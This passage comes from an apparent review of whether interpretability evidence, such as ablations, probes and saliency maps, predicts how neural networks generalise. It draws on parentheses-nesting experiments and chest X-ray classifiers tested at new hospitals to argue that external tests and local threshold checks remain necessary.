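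Some heads predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule but did not cause it to. When the researchers forced every head to spread its attention evenly, networks with one type of head did worse on the new strings, as expected. But networks with another type did better, so those heads had been making the networks less likely to follow the rule.

Removal tests on familiar strings also poorly predicted the effect of the same removal on new strings. Evening out the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the new ones, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.24. An auditor who removes a variable and sees no change on ordinary test data should repeat the removal on unusual cases before concluding that the network doesn't use the variable.

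*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) found that features with a causal role predicted a model's correctness better than features without one when conditions changed. Across five language tasks, the researchers predicted whether an answer would be right by checking whether the model had computed the intermediate values that a correct solution needs. The parentheses study doesn't contradict this, because it shows that a non-causal pattern can be informative but not that it is the best predictor.

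These results are good evidence that hidden layers can contain information that held-out accuracy does not reflect, but that information is hard to use for a single real network. Li and colleagues could train hundreds of networks and check their predictions against strings with known answers. A hospital usually has one network, and if it has labelled examples of the new conditions, it can test the network on them directly.

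*Exactness at Inference* (2026) makes a stronger claim, proposing that a system generalises outside its training distribution only if its representation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. This may be a useful standard for arithmetic, where we know that process, but an auditor can't check a medical network against it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), which favours using internal evidence, acknowledges that detecting failures to generalise is still a significant challenge.

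### What tests at new hospitals found

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) trained two networks on X-rays from one US hospital and tested them at another in California and at two in Hanoi. The networks still ranked patients well. One network's average AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 on the findings shared with the Californian data, and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on those shared with the Vietnamese data. Cleaner labels may explain the rise.

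The decision thresholds transferred much less well. At the original hospital, the same network detected 42.4% of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs). In California it detected 0.8%, or about one of 121 cases, although its AUROC for oedema was still above 0.82. A claim that the network "generalises to new hospitals" would be reasonable for its rankings but badly wrong for its yes/no answers. The team needs to state in the validation case which of these the claim covers, and needs local data to check the threshold.

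The researchers also tested whether *saliency maps*, heatmaps of the image areas that most influenced an output, could be used to warn doctors about individual mistakes. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and added this measurement to a detector based mainly on how far the network's score was from its threshold. This never raised the detector's AUROC by more than 0.011. For one network, the link between a plausible map and a correct answer reversed between hospitals, so adding the measurement made the detector worse in Hanoi.

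How far a score was above the threshold is a simpler signal than how concentrated the map was, and it was better at filtering out wrong findings. In Hanoi, 56.6% of that network's positive findings were wrong. The error rate was 42.1% in the half with scores furthest above the threshold and 50.3% in the half with the most concentrated maps.

This is strong evidence against relying on heatmaps to catch errors, but weaker evidence against examining hidden layers in general, because the researchers did not test probes, clusters or the removal of variables. They also point out that the basic heatmap only rearranges the score it is supposed to explain in networks with a common type of output layer, including one of the two here. That heatmap therefore can't supply independent evidence.

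The fairness study by Yang and colleagues gives more support to internal evidence. In that study, a probe was a better guide to fairness at new hospitals than an output test, because the output test used data from the wrong population.

But the researchers needed data from the new hospitals to discover this, and measuring the gap at a particular hospital still requires a test there. One network trained on Californian X-rays classified ill men and women as healthy at almost the same rate. On X-rays from Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

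If a network fails an external test, good results from its hidden layers can't justify the claim. If it passes but its representations look fractured or factorise poorly, the claim still holds for the conditions tested. The team should then test rare combinations next, where Kumar and colleagues expect fractures to do the most harm, and validate the network again whenever developers train it further.
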